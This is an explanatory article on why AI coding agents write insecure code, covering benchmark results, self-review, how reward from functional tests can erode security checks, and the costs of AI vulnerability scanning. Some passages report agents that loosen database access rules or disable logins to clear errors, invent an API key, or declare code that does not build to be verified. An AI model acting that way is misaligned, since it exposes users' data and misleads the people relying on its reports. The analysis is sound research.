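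The gains are smaller when tests run the code. On CWEval, Xu and colleagues gave six open-weight models ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed both kinds of test. The models solved 49.7% of the tasks with the plain request, 61.9% with a reminder and 69.6% when told the relevant risks. The improvement still suggests that the models have knowledge they don't use, but even when told the risks they failed about 30% of the tasks, far more than the few percent of failures that the judge model found in the commercial models' code.

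### What a reminder can cost

Security reminders can also make code less likely to work, which is a reason not to add one to every request. Wang and colleagues measured this on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems that mostly have nothing to do with security. With a reminder, the share of problems that OpenAI's o4-mini solved fell from 73.1% to 69.0%. For o3, it fell from 59.4% to 52.3% according to their table, although their text gives a slightly smaller drop. Three of four open-weight models also did worse, by 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points, and the fourth improved by 1.2.

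This doesn't contradict the LSCBench result, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Unlike an LSCBench task, a competition problem usually has no vulnerability to prevent, so a model that looks for one can only waste effort or add a check that rejects valid input. The LSCBench agents could also build and run the project, so they could notice when a check broke something. On LiveCodeBench, the models got a single attempt at each problem, which also means that some of the drop could be chance. o3 and o4-mini are also much older than the models in the LSCBench runs. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

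Larger programs provide some evidence too. Xu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B write complete server applications for BaxBench. A reminder lowered its functional pass rate by 1.3 points and raised its joint pass rate by 3.6. Listing the relevant risks lowered the functional rate by 3.9 points and raised the joint rate by 8.4. The trade is worth making on tasks like these, since a working application that can be attacked isn't much of a success. It isn't worth making for a puzzle with no attacker, where security checks have no benefit.

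### Can models find the flaws in their own code?

A model that writes a flaw and then points it out clearly had some of the knowledge it needed. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) includes an example from its comparison of seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python tasks. The static analyser CodeQL could not find six of the weakness types being studied, so the researchers had GPT-4o search for those in all seven tools' code. GPT-4o reported 60 vulnerabilities in the 81 programs it had written itself, half of them involving poorly protected passwords.

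Some of the programs even included warnings, such as the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Morkonda and colleagues argue that the tools put function ahead of security. That seems a fair description of the code, but programming tutorials contain many comments like this one, so a model could be imitating the flaw and the warning together.

The 60 reports aren't a proper test of self-review because the request listed the six weakness types to look for, which is much more help than a general request to check the code. Morkonda and colleagues looked over the reports by hand but don't give an error rate.

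*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested self-review in 20 models, now well out of date. Each model wrote 324 programs and was then asked to find and repair the vulnerabilities in them. A judge model decided which programs were vulnerable.

One column of Mou and colleagues' results seems to be mislabelled. It is labelled as the share of vulnerable programs that each model caught, but the percentages match the underlying counts only if they are the share of secure programs that the model correctly called secure. If so, GPT-4o flagged 68 of its 88 vulnerable programs, but also 87 of its 236 secure ones. It repaired 43 of the 88. Llama 3 8B, which the paper singles out for catching 92% of its own vulnerabilities, would have caught about 21%.

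They also report that most models are good at recognising vulnerable code written by an older model, but about 90% of the programs in that test were vulnerable. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would score 94.6 out of 100 on their measure, the same score as GPT-4o. When the models had to identify the type of vulnerability, GPT-4o scored 36.

Self-review improves the code somewhat. Xu and colleagues had their four smaller models write a draft, describe what was wrong with it and then repair it in a fresh session. The share rated safe rose from 17.8% for the drafts to 54.9% after repair. That is higher than the 33.9% from a simple reminder but far below the 91.2% the same models reached when a larger model named the risks.

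Having a model write its own hints about what could go wrong before it writes the code is less effective. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), this reduced insecure code by only 1.9% on average, and by 12.4% for GPT-4o, which benefited most. The hints helped more when they were relevant and precise, but the smaller models often wrote irrelevant or imprecise ones. Some of those models wrote slightly less secure code with their hints than without them.

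So GPT-4o knew a good deal about security that it didn't use, while smaller models had less unused knowledge than their responses to named risks might suggest. These experiments all used small or outdated models, so they can't show how well a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would review its own work.

### Some weaknesses are much harder than others

Wu and colleagues sorted the LSCBench vulnerabilities into eight families and pooled the results of all six models, without reminders.

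| Family | Joint pass rate | An example of what the code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Check that a list isn't empty before reading its first item |
| Paths and files | 24.3% | Keep a file name from leading outside its folder |
| Injection | 23.9% | Keep a user's text from becoming part of a command |
| Deserialization | 19.0% | Refuse to create arbitrary objects from uploaded text |
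| Access control | 18.3% | Check whether this user may change this record |
| Input validation | 14.6% | Reject values that the program should not accept |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% | Refuse to fetch a private address or file for a user |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Leave secrets out of what the program displays |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker couldn't reach directly. The six models made 126 attempts at tasks with this weakness, and only three attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. For information exposure, only one of 144 attempts did.

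Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that memory checks are part of writing a loop or a function well, so a careful programmer includes them without thinking about attackers. In one task, the agent had to write code for libheif, an image-reading library, to follow references from one image to another. A malicious file could contain an image with no references. Five of the six models handled this case. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, never discussed it in its reasoning but wrote a loop that stops when there are no references left to follow. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first item without checking that it existed, as the original vulnerable code had done, and its program crashed.

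The families at the bottom depend more on a policy that isn't in the request. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, has a function that fetches whatever a given address points to, including files on the server's disk. The official fix adds a check that the file is inside LocalAI's model folder. All six models left this check out, working from a description that didn't include which files were off limits. Their code worked as described, but a user could ask the server for its list of accounts and get it.

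A general reminder to write secure code doesn't specify which files are private, and it helped little with request forgery and information exposure. Among the three models that responded to the reminder on LSCBench, the joint pass rate reached about 50% for memory safety, paths and deserialization, but stayed low for those two families.

But missing instructions don't excuse all of these failures. In another task, the agents had to write part of the settings for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, including a field called `password`. All six models wrote it so that the tool would print the password along with the other settings, because that is how the neighbouring fields worked. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program and confirmed that the field appeared in the output. The user hadn't said to hide the password, but a security-minded programmer would have known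 to do so.

The split between local checks and policies also doesn't explain some results. The joint pass rate for injection was 23.9% overall, but it ranged from 35% for operating system command injection to 5% for code injection, where a user's text runs as part of the program. Code injection doesn't obviously depend more on an unstated policy than command injection does. Some of these groups contain only seven to nine vulnerabilities, so a few unusually hard ones could lower a group's pass rate considerably.

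### The archive that could run code

One of Kimi K3's attempts shows that an agent can be careful without considering an attacker. The model had to rebuild the part of a Java application that exports settings as a ZIP archive and imports them again. The settings are in YAML, a common text format for configuration files. The task description required parsing each file as YAML but didn't specify how.

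In a YAML settings file, a tag starting with `!!` can name a Java class, and the parser that Kimi K3 used will then create an object of that class. Creating an object of some classes has side effects, such as opening a file for writing. An attacker who can upload an archive can therefore trigger these effects just by having the server read the settings.

Kimi K3 first read the description and eleven related files. It then wrote 207 lines of Java, including this call:

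```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

The agent didn't have the internet access that the usual build tool needed, so it found copies of the required libraries on the machine and compiled the project another way. It then wrote and ran 27 checks, and noticed that a corrupt archive produced a success message with zero settings imported, instead of the error the description required. It fixed this, added six more checks, and submitted the code once all 33 passed. The whole run took about 19 minutes.

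Kimi K3's code passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. In three of the security tests, an uploaded archive created a file on the server. In the fourth, the archive made the server contact an address the testers controlled. Kimi K3 had tested its code with a broken archive but not a malicious one.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the problem by adding `SafeConstructor`, an option in the same library that rejects such tags. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same call as Kimi K3, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's program didn't compile.

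The models that failed may still have known about this attack. Morkonda and colleagues found no unsafe YAML loading in the Python code from the seven older tools they tested, which used safe functions such as `yaml.safe_load()`. Python has a well-known safe function with "safe" in its name, while the shortest call in the Java library was the dangerous one. The models may have learned which function people usually call in each language, rather than the general rule that uploaded text shouldn't be able to create arbitrary objects. Wu and colleagues reran some models with a reminder, but not Kimi K3, so they didn't directly test whether it knew how to prevent the attack.

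### What went wrong in 120 failed attempts

Security experts on Wu and colleagues' team also read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that each model tended to fail in its own way.

Kimi K3 treated the description as a complete list of requirements and left out any defense that wasn't on it. When one of its own tests turned up something suspicious, it treated the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the description was ambiguous, and sometimes wrote a security check that the program never called. In both cases, the model seems to have had a chance to use security knowledge but didn't use it.

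DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gaps in basic defenses. Some of its validation code didn't actually validate anything, and it used functions from the wrong version of a library. When the YAML program above wouldn't build because it called a function that doesn't exist, DeepSeek V4 Pro attributed the failure to the missing internet connection and declared the file verified. Missing knowledge is a more natural explanation here, and it would fit with how little the reminder helped this model. Qwen3.8-Max's failures were mostly programs that froze or ran too slowly, so both explanations are less relevant to them.

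The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a different problem. They often remembered the original project's code well enough to reproduce it, including the vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes replaced a strict check with a looser one. Most of LSCBench comes from public projects, so models may reproduce insecure code more often there than when writing new software. Claude Fable 5 also failed some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them, which doesn't reflect its coding ability.

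Wu and colleagues describe these patterns but don't count how many of the 120 attempts fit each one, so readers can't tell from the audit how much of the gap comes from each cause.

### How much is each cause responsible for?

The reminder runs give a rough minimum for how much of the gap between functionality and security comes from knowledge the models have but don't use. A one-sentence general reminder cut GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on LSCBench from 64 points to 41, or by about 36%. The gap shrank by 25% for GLM-5.3, about 20% for Qwen3.8-Max and 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though most of DeepSeek's reduction came from writing fewer working programs. The true share is probably higher, because naming the specific weakness worked better than a general reminder on both benchmarks where Xu and colleagues compared the two across several models. They didn't run LSCBench, however.

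Missing information can explain at most roughly 43% of the attempts that worked but were insecure. By Wu and colleagues' figures, that is the share in the families where they think the defense depends on an unstated policy: access control, input validation, request forgery and information exposure. The real share should be well below that, because models sometimes secured such tasks without being told the policy, and a cautious default, like not printing passwords, would have prevented some of the failures.

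The remaining failures could come from missing knowledge, or from knowledge that models use only when given a more specific prompt than anyone has tried on LSCBench. For the leading models and familiar weaknesses, missing knowledge is probably the smallest of the three causes, because these models rarely produced code that the judge model rated unsafe once the request named the risk. Missing knowledge matters more for small models, which often couldn't name the risk themselves, and perhaps for complicated flaws like those in LSCBench.

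## How could training teach a model to leave checks out?

Rewarding a model only for passing functional tests can teach it to leave out security checks, at least if the model is small. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on database tasks, and the share of its programs that appeared open to SQL injection rose from 12% to 94%. But on a broader set of tasks prone to security flaws, a model of the same size had a detected flaw in 63% of its working programs both before and after such training.

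Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for a leading model. The claim that functional tests taught GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to skip checks is therefore an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Three earlier stages of training also affect how often a model writes a check that nobody asked for.

### Imitation of public code

Pretraining makes a model roughly as likely to write a check as the people whose code it learned from. Insecure patterns are common in public code, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models.

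A model can also leave checks out more often than its training data does. Suppose 60% of the greeting pages in the data lack an escape call, and nothing in the request indicates whether the user wants one. A model that samples in proportion to the frequencies it learned leaves the call out 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely continuation leaves it out every time.

Signed tokens show how closely models follow common usage. After a login, many websites give the browser a cryptographically signed token and check the signature on each later visit. A careful program also specifies which signing algorithm it accepts. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs failed the security test for this kind of task, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The insecure programs they read checked the signature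 but accepted any algorithm from the same group.

The Python programs did better because the Python library won't read a token unless the programmer names an algorithm. Any working example a model learned from must therefore include the check, so the model can learn to include it without learning which attack it prevents. A Python program without the check would also fail its functional tests, so later training should favour it too.

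A model trained only to imitate code would leave out security checks about as often as the code it was trained on. If a model stops writing checks that it used to write, a later stage of training must be the cause.

### Answers to the literal request

What a model learns from instruction tuning depends heavily on which answers count as good. If the people who write the answers aim only to do what the request asks, the four-line greeting page is a perfect answer. Each example like that makes the model slightly more likely to leave out the escape call, and each example that includes the call makes the model slightly less likely to omit it.

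The answers a model is tuned on can make a big difference to how secure its code is. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes an experiment in which tuning CodeLlama-7B, an older open-weight model, on secure answers raised the secure share of its programs from 47.6% to 69.8%. This doesn't show that tuning on ordinary answers teaches a model to leave checks out, because it may just fail to teach the model to add them.

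Leading developers say they want their models to look beyond the literal request. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to meet standards that users expect but don't state, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Anthropic also reasons that someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. In the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI similarly asks them to consider what the user evidently intends as well as the wording, without overstepping.

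These rules seem to clearly cover a missing escape call. But a written rule changes a model's code only if training makes the model follow it. On LSCBench, most working programs from both companies' models were still vulnerable.

### Ratings by people who run the code

A rater who only runs the greeting page can't see the escape call, so ratings don't consistently reward it. Reading the code might not help much, because people who had an AI assistant in Perry and colleagues' experiment tended to overrate the security of their code.

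Raters notice some security checks, but mostly as a nuisance. For example, a login page might lock the account after three wrong passwords. A rater who mistypes their password three times could easily prefer the page without the lock.

On the other hand, preference training may favour checks by accident. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. A second model, which learns to predict human choices, gives the reward. Code with more checks is usually longer, so a preference for length could help security. But Kadam notes that Singhal's study didn't measure code quality, so it's unclear whether preference training encourages or discourages checks overall.

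### Eight greeting pages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method of reinforcement learning from tests. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) used it to train code models in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, but every reward they tried included security, so we can't tell from their results what training on functional tests alone does.

In GRPO, the model writes several programs for the same task, and each program gets a score called its advantage:

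advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage in either direction changes the likelihood more.

Suppose a model writes eight greeting pages, two of which escape the name. A page earns a reward of 1 if it passes every functional test and 0 otherwise. If the only test uses the name "Ada", all eight pages pass. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this group.

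Now suppose the test searches the page's source for "Hello, O'Brien!". The two escaped pages fail, because `escape()` replaces the apostrophe with a code. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each escaped page gets an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73. The other six get about +0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on the lines that all the pages share roughly cancel out. The remaining push is against the escape call, the only thing that differs between the pages.

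Training can also discourage a check that doesn't break any test, because adding it creates another chance for a mistake. The `escape()` function needs an import line at the top of the program. Suppose the test uses "Ada" again, but one of the two escaped pages lacks the import and crashes. That page gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The two escaped pages average −1.13, even though the correctly escaped one passes.

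| What happens | Six plain pages | Two escaped pages |
|---|---|---|
| All eight pass | 0 each | 0 each |
| The test rejects the escaped apostrophe | +0.58 each | −1.73 each |
| One escaped page forgets the import | +0.38 each | +0.38 and −2.65 |

In the first row, the reward doesn't distinguish between safe and unsafe pages, so training roughly preserves whatever habit the model already had. In the other two rows, the reward works against the check, so training weakens the habit of including it each time the model does so. The habit could still weaken in the first case, because the same network writes all kinds of programs. If training on other tasks made the model favour shorter code, for instance, it could drop the escape call even though including the call had never lowered its reward.

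Training can also favour a check. If one of the plain pages crashes instead, both escaped pages get +0.38. That would be a coincidence, but some checks reliably help programs pass tests. If a functional test includes an empty list, a program that checks for one before reading the first item will pass, and a program that doesn't may crash. This might partly explain why models did best at memory safety on LSCBench.

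Partial credit doesn't necessarily weaken the pressure to leave checks out. Yao and colleagues use the share of tests passed as the reward, and *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that also gives points for code that merely runs or produces output. Suppose the two escaped pages fail one test in ten and so get a reward of 0.9 instead of 0. The differences between rewards and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages are again −1.73 and +0.58. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, they would be only −0.075 and +0.025.

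How often each case occurs in real training depends on the tests, and the leading labs mostly don't publish those.

### The same models before and after

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how training on functional tests affects security. They started with three instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder family, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained them with a reward based on functional tests alone, to compare it with one that also counted security.

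One set of tasks, SafeSQL, asks for programs that look things up in a database. There are two common ways to put a user's text into a query:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room_type}'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (room_type,))
```

The first line pastes the user's text into the command, so a user can type in a command of their own. The second sends the text separately, so the database treats it only as a value. Both lines find the same rooms when the user enters an ordinary room type.

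The other set, SecCodePLT+, covers 17 types of weakness. For both sets, Yao and colleagues used a static analyser they had built, which looks for a path from user input to a dangerous function with no safeguard in between. The last column of the table gives the conditional vulnerability rate according to this analyser, calculated from their figures.

| Tasks | Model size | Working programs | Programs with no detected flaw | Working programs with a detected flaw |
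|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 51% → 97% |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 55% → 93% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 9% → 96% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 71% → 88% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 61% → 73% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 63% → 63% |

On SafeSQL, the 7B model could write safe queries before training but rarely did so afterward. It initially solved 55 of the 85 test tasks, and 50 of those programs had no detected flaw. After training, it solved 74, and only three of those programs had no detected flaw.

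The results on SecCodePLT+ were milder. Working code from the two smaller models became more likely to have a detected flaw, but the rate for the 7B model didn't change. All three models also solved many more tasks, so the number of working programs with no detected flaw rose at every size, from 18 to 47 out of 164 for the 7B model. Someone who cared only about that number would have preferred the model trained on functional tests.

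It's unclear why SafeSQL went so badly. Safe and unsafe queries can both pass the tests, so one might expect training to favor neither. Judging by the published rates, safe programs also don't seem to have failed more often before training. At that point, 50 of the 7B model's 75 safe programs worked, compared with five of its ten flagged ones. For the 3B model, the rates were almost equal, at 59% and 61%.

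However, these totals combine easy and hard tasks and include only one program per task. In a complicated query, every question mark needs a matching value in the right position, so the safe version may fail more often than the unsafe one on the same task. This would be the same kind of problem as the forgotten import. Yao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Their results on code style look more like what happens when training neither rewards nor penalizes a habit. They also trained the models on ordinary programming problems using only functional tests, and used a tool to look for faults such as missing type annotations, which are notes on what kind of data a function takes and returns. Python code usually runs the same with or without these annotations. The share of programs with no such faults went from 14.1% to 14.6% for the 3B model and from 15.8% to 15.0% for the 7B model.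 It fell more for the smallest model, from 21.8% to 17.3%.

Yao and colleagues designed their analyser to miss as little as possible, so it probably flags some safe code. But false alarms can't easily explain a jump from 12% to 94% with the same analyser, unless training happened to produce a safe style that the analyser wrongly flags. A bigger problem is that the result may not extend to models from leading labs. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and each set had only a few hundred training tasks, all chosen because a naive answer could be insecure. A leading lab trains on a far broader mixture, in which some tasks might reinforce a habit that others weaken.

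### Removing a guard to clear an error

Agents sometimes remove existing checks. Vir's *The Reality of Vibe Coding* (2026), which draws on research at Columbia University, describes agents that removed validation checks, loosened database rules or disabled logins just to clear an error.

In one example, Vir got a "Permission Denied" message when fetching data from Supabase, a hosted database service. The agent suggested a new access rule with the condition `USING (true)`. The condition determines which rows a visitor can read, and `true` holds for every row. The error went away, but anyone on the internet could now read the table.

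Mistakes in these settings can expose sensitive data. Vir cites a report by the security firm Wiz on Moltbook, a vibe-coded site whose misconfigured Supabase database exposed 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. The article doesn't show that an agent loosened a rule there to clear an error.

The Columbia study behind Vir's article is DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026). The lab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into types. The lab found that agents often ignored safety checks and prioritized code that runs over code that is correct. In one diary app, an agent made up a key for an outside service instead of asking for a real one. The service rejected the key, so the user saw a stock sentence rather than a summary of their diary entry.

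The observation that agents remove guards to clear errors comes from Vir's later article, not from DAPLab. Neither source gives a count, but about 8% of the vulnerabilities found in the audit by Deng and colleagues arose this way.

Reinforcement learning from tests could teach a model to leave checks out. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix the permission error. The attempts that open the table to everyone will all pass, while some of those that set up proper access rules will contain a mistake and fail. The attempts that open the table then get a higher advantage on average, so training reinforces them more.

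Vir blames training too, arguing that models are optimised for acceptance and that the simplest way to get a user to accept code is often to make the error disappear. But an agent could do the same thing without such training. It is asked to fix an error, and its pretraining data probably includes plenty of advice to fix permission errors by loosening permissions. Vir's observations are consistent with both explanations.

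### What the larger models suggest

Veracode found that models built specially for coding passed 51% of its security tasks, while general models passed 52%. If functional tests generally pushed models away from security checks, the coding models might have done worse. The similar scores are weak evidence against strong pressure of this kind, and also against the hope that models better at programming automatically write safer code. The evidence is weak because a developer can specialise a model by giving it more code to imitate, without any extra reinforcement learning from tests.

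Reasoning models are a somewhat better comparison, because developers usually train them heavily on problems that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. In Veracode's data they did better than other models, with 56% against 51%. Veracode hypothesizes that the reasoning works like an internal code review. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which reasoning models and other models produced vulnerable code at similar rates. Neither result suggests that this training does much overall harm to security, although the reasoning could be offsetting some harm.

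Qwen 3 Coder may be a case in which training made a model's code less secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that it was the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses they examined most closely. Its gap was about the same as the previous flagship's at one attempt but 7.4 points wider at fifty. Training on tests might cause the wider gap if it makes a model settle on one way of solving each task.

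But Qwen 3 Coder ran without reasoning, while the flagships before and after it reasoned, so its specialisation may not be what widened the gap. The middle releases from Z.ai and Moonshot, which were general models, showed the same widening at fifty attempts. All three Moonshot models in the study reasoned. Moonshot's next release, Kimi K2.7 Code, is also specialised for coding, but its gap at one attempt was narrower than that of the family's first model.

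The general trend would also be hard to explain if training strongly discouraged checks. Reinforcement learning from tests became a much larger part of training between 2024 and 2026, yet the newest flagship in every family wrote more working, secure code than the first. Kadam likewise found that security rises with capability across thirteen current models. But developers may have added security training over the same period, so the improvement doesn't show that training on functional tests is harmless.

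Training could still discourage particular checks in a model that is improving overall. One possible example is the newest flagship models' use of regular expressions where earlier models used plain text search. Regular expressions might pass functional tests that plain text search fails, so a model could easily learn to prefer them from those tests, but nobody has traced the habit to a stage of training.

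Wu and colleagues found another hint that writing secure code is a habit. For most models and task sizes on LSCBench, agents took about as many steps to write secure programs as to write working but vulnerable ones. In the secure attempts, the agent generally wrote the code differently rather than adding a round of checking. This is consistent with a habit learned in training, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

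Researchers rarely collect the data that could identify the cause. Of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any aspect of code quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Wu and colleagues suggest that missing defenses could result from the field's focus on training agents to pass tests. Several of them work on Alibaba's Qwen team, so they are closer to the training of a leading model than most people who write about this, but they ran no training experiment to test the idea.

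## Why do pipelines leave out the search for vulnerabilities?

Searching for vulnerabilities costs money every time, may turn up nothing, and mostly protects people other than the team that pays for it. In one benchmark, AI reviewers found vulnerabilities for between $0.47 and $21.92 each, which is cheap compared with the damage a serious one can do. But a team that would bear only a few percent of that damage can still save money by skipping the search. A bigger budget also does little for security unless someone spends it looking for flaws.

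### Two different jobs

An agent asked to add a greeting page can stop when the page appears and the functional tests pass. A search for vulnerabilities has no such stopping point. Even after a reviewer finds a missing escape call, there may be another flaw in the next file. If the reviewer finds nothing, either the code is safe or the search wasn't good enough.

Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes a tool in which several Claude agents map a project, list likely threats, look for flaws and check each other's findings. Two scans of the same code can produce different findings, so Anthropic advises customers to scan regularly. For large projects, it recommends scanning one area at a time. Each report lists what the scan did and didn't examine.

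Searching for vulnerabilities also requires reading more code than writing a feature does. An agent can write the greeting page without looking at most of the website. To decide whether a function that opens a file is safe, a reviewer has to find out where the file name comes from and whether anything checks it before the file is opened, which may mean reading code that nobody has changed for years.

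*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a search goes on this kind of reading. It gave four agents ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects. For each task, the agent received the project's code and a place to start, and had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program. Each agent did every task once without any cost-saving method and once with each of four such methods, for a total of 200 runs.

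The runs used 777 million tokens in total, or about 3.9 million each. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and vendors usually charge for them. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and working out what was wrong with it and how to trigger the flaw took another 17.3%. These shares include the earlier parts of each session, which the model has to process again at every step. A third of the runs still failed, most often because the agent couldn't work out how to trigger a flaw.

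Every project in this study contained a vulnerability, and the agents knew where to begin. An ordinary review is harder without those advantages, but a reviewer can often report a flaw without building a working attack.

### Eight minutes or several hours

Snyk, which sells security tools, has published a direct comparison of costs in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. Tal, Liu and three colleagues (2026), all Snyk employees, ran the company's own static analyser and several AI reviewers on 20 open-source web applications. Their benchmark, VulnBench 2.0, contains 108 vulnerabilities that an outside attacker could reach, 62 of which involve more than one file. Some came with applications that were made insecure on purpose for demonstrations, and the team planted the others with the help of AI models.

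A tool got credit only if it named the right type of weakness and pointed to the right place. For most of the vulnerabilities, it had to locate both where the attacker's input enters and where it does damage, each to within two lines. The table shows five of the nine setups tested. The total costs and the last figure for Opus 5 are calculated from the other reported numbers.

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found (of 108) | Reports to read | Model cost, all 20 applications | Model cost per vulnerability found |
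|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code (static analyser) | 89 | 425 | none | none |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, high effort | 85 | 114 | about $165 | about $1.90 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5, high effort | 73 | 98 | about $39 | $0.54 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | about $21 | $0.47 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | about $745 | $21.92 |

Snyk Code finished all 20 applications in 8 minutes. The AI reviewers scored in the same way took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. Averaged over the applications, Snyk Code found 82.4% of the vulnerabilities and Opus 5 found 79.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two tools found partly different vulnerabilities, and together they found 101 of the 108.

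A team that runs only the fast scan may miss broken access control, an important type of flaw that lets users reach records or change fields that should be off limits. Snyk Code found none of the three vulnerabilities of this type, while the Claude setups found two or three. Three cases are too few to give a rate, but broken access control was the most common problem in Deng and colleagues' audit of vibe-coded applications.

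The fast scan also takes more time than it seems to, because someone has to read the results. If a person spends ten minutes on each report, Snyk Code's 425 reports take about 71 hours and Opus 5's 114 take about 19. Of Snyk Code's 336 reports that matched nothing in the benchmark, 195 were about passwords or keys written into the code, which the benchmark doesn't count even when the problem is real. Among reports of the types the benchmark does count, 69% of Snyk Code's and 81% of Opus 5's matched a known vulnerability.

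Some of the unmatched findings were correct too. Tal and colleagues examined 15 that several AI tools agreed on and Snyk Code had not reported, and judged 13 real. These 15 were the most credible of the unmatched findings, so the others probably include more false alarms.

The figures for cost per vulnerability are less reliable than the totals. GPT-5.6 Sol often pointed to the first line of a function when the dangerous call was several lines further down. It identified the right file for 80 vulnerabilities, and if all of those counted, each would have cost about $9. The applications also had many flaws, with a median of five each. Opus 5 cost about $8 per application and would probably have cost nearly as much if there had been little to find. If one application in ten had a single vulnerability and the rest had none, each vulnerability found would cost about $100.

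Snyk's involvement could have tilted the comparison, although the paper describes possible biases in both directions. Five of the applications had appeared in Snyk's product demonstrations, but leaving them out didn't change which two tools came first. The opposite bias could come from GPT-5.6 and Anthropic models, which helped plant flaws that models from the same families later had to find. Each AI setup ran only once per application, and the costs leave out Snyk's licence fee.

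### Weaknesses the review leaves out on purpose

A pipeline can include a security review and still not search for some weaknesses. The AI reviewer that did best in Snyk's test was `/security-review`, a command built into Claude Code. It comes with instructions that tell the model what to report. In the version that Tal and colleagues tested, these exclude attacks that freeze a program with a slow regular expression. They also ask the model to report two other weaknesses only when it is extremely confident:

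- Open redirects, which send visitors to an address an attacker chose. The faulty `example.com` check in CWEval allows this.
- Prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share.

Twenty of the benchmark's vulnerabilities belong to these three types. Snyk Code found 18 of them, and Opus 5 with the built-in instructions found nine. When Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with a general request to audit the code, the same model found 16.

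In this test, such exclusions hardly reduced the number of useless warnings developers would get, which would have been a good reason for them. On the 19 applications where both versions finished, the general request found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities and the built-in instructions found 83. The share of reports that matched a known vulnerability was about the same, at 73% and 75%, and the general request cost 37% less. It ran only once, a month after the main test, so the exact savings may differ if the test is repeated.

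The regular-expression exclusion matters particularly for AI-written code, because Santos de Moura and colleagues found this weakness getting worse in the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A team that wrote its code with one of those models and reviewed it with this command would probably not learn of the problem.

### What vendors charge

Anthropic's review service for teams costs more per run than the Claude Code scans in Snyk's test, which averaged roughly $2 to $8 per application. The service checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, for ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. Customers can run it once per pull request or again after every update. At $20 per review, reviewing four updates costs $80.

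Code Review gives customers several ways to spend less, all of which mean fewer reviews. They can set a monthly spending limit, and once they reach it, the service skips reviews and posts a comment saying so. They can also start reviews by hand, which Anthropic suggests for projects with many changes. Findings never block a change from going into the product, and neither do reviews that crash or run out of time.

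Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes a separate service that monitors whole projects for vulnerabilities. The service scans all the code, then checks new changes, adjusting how much it reads to their risk and complexity. Customers pay only for tokens, and eligible companies get up to $25,000 in free credits per month for two months, ending on 31 December 2026. According to OpenAI, its competing service, Codex Security, can also scan either a full project or just the changes. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*, reports that OpenAI added continuous review of new changes in September 2026.

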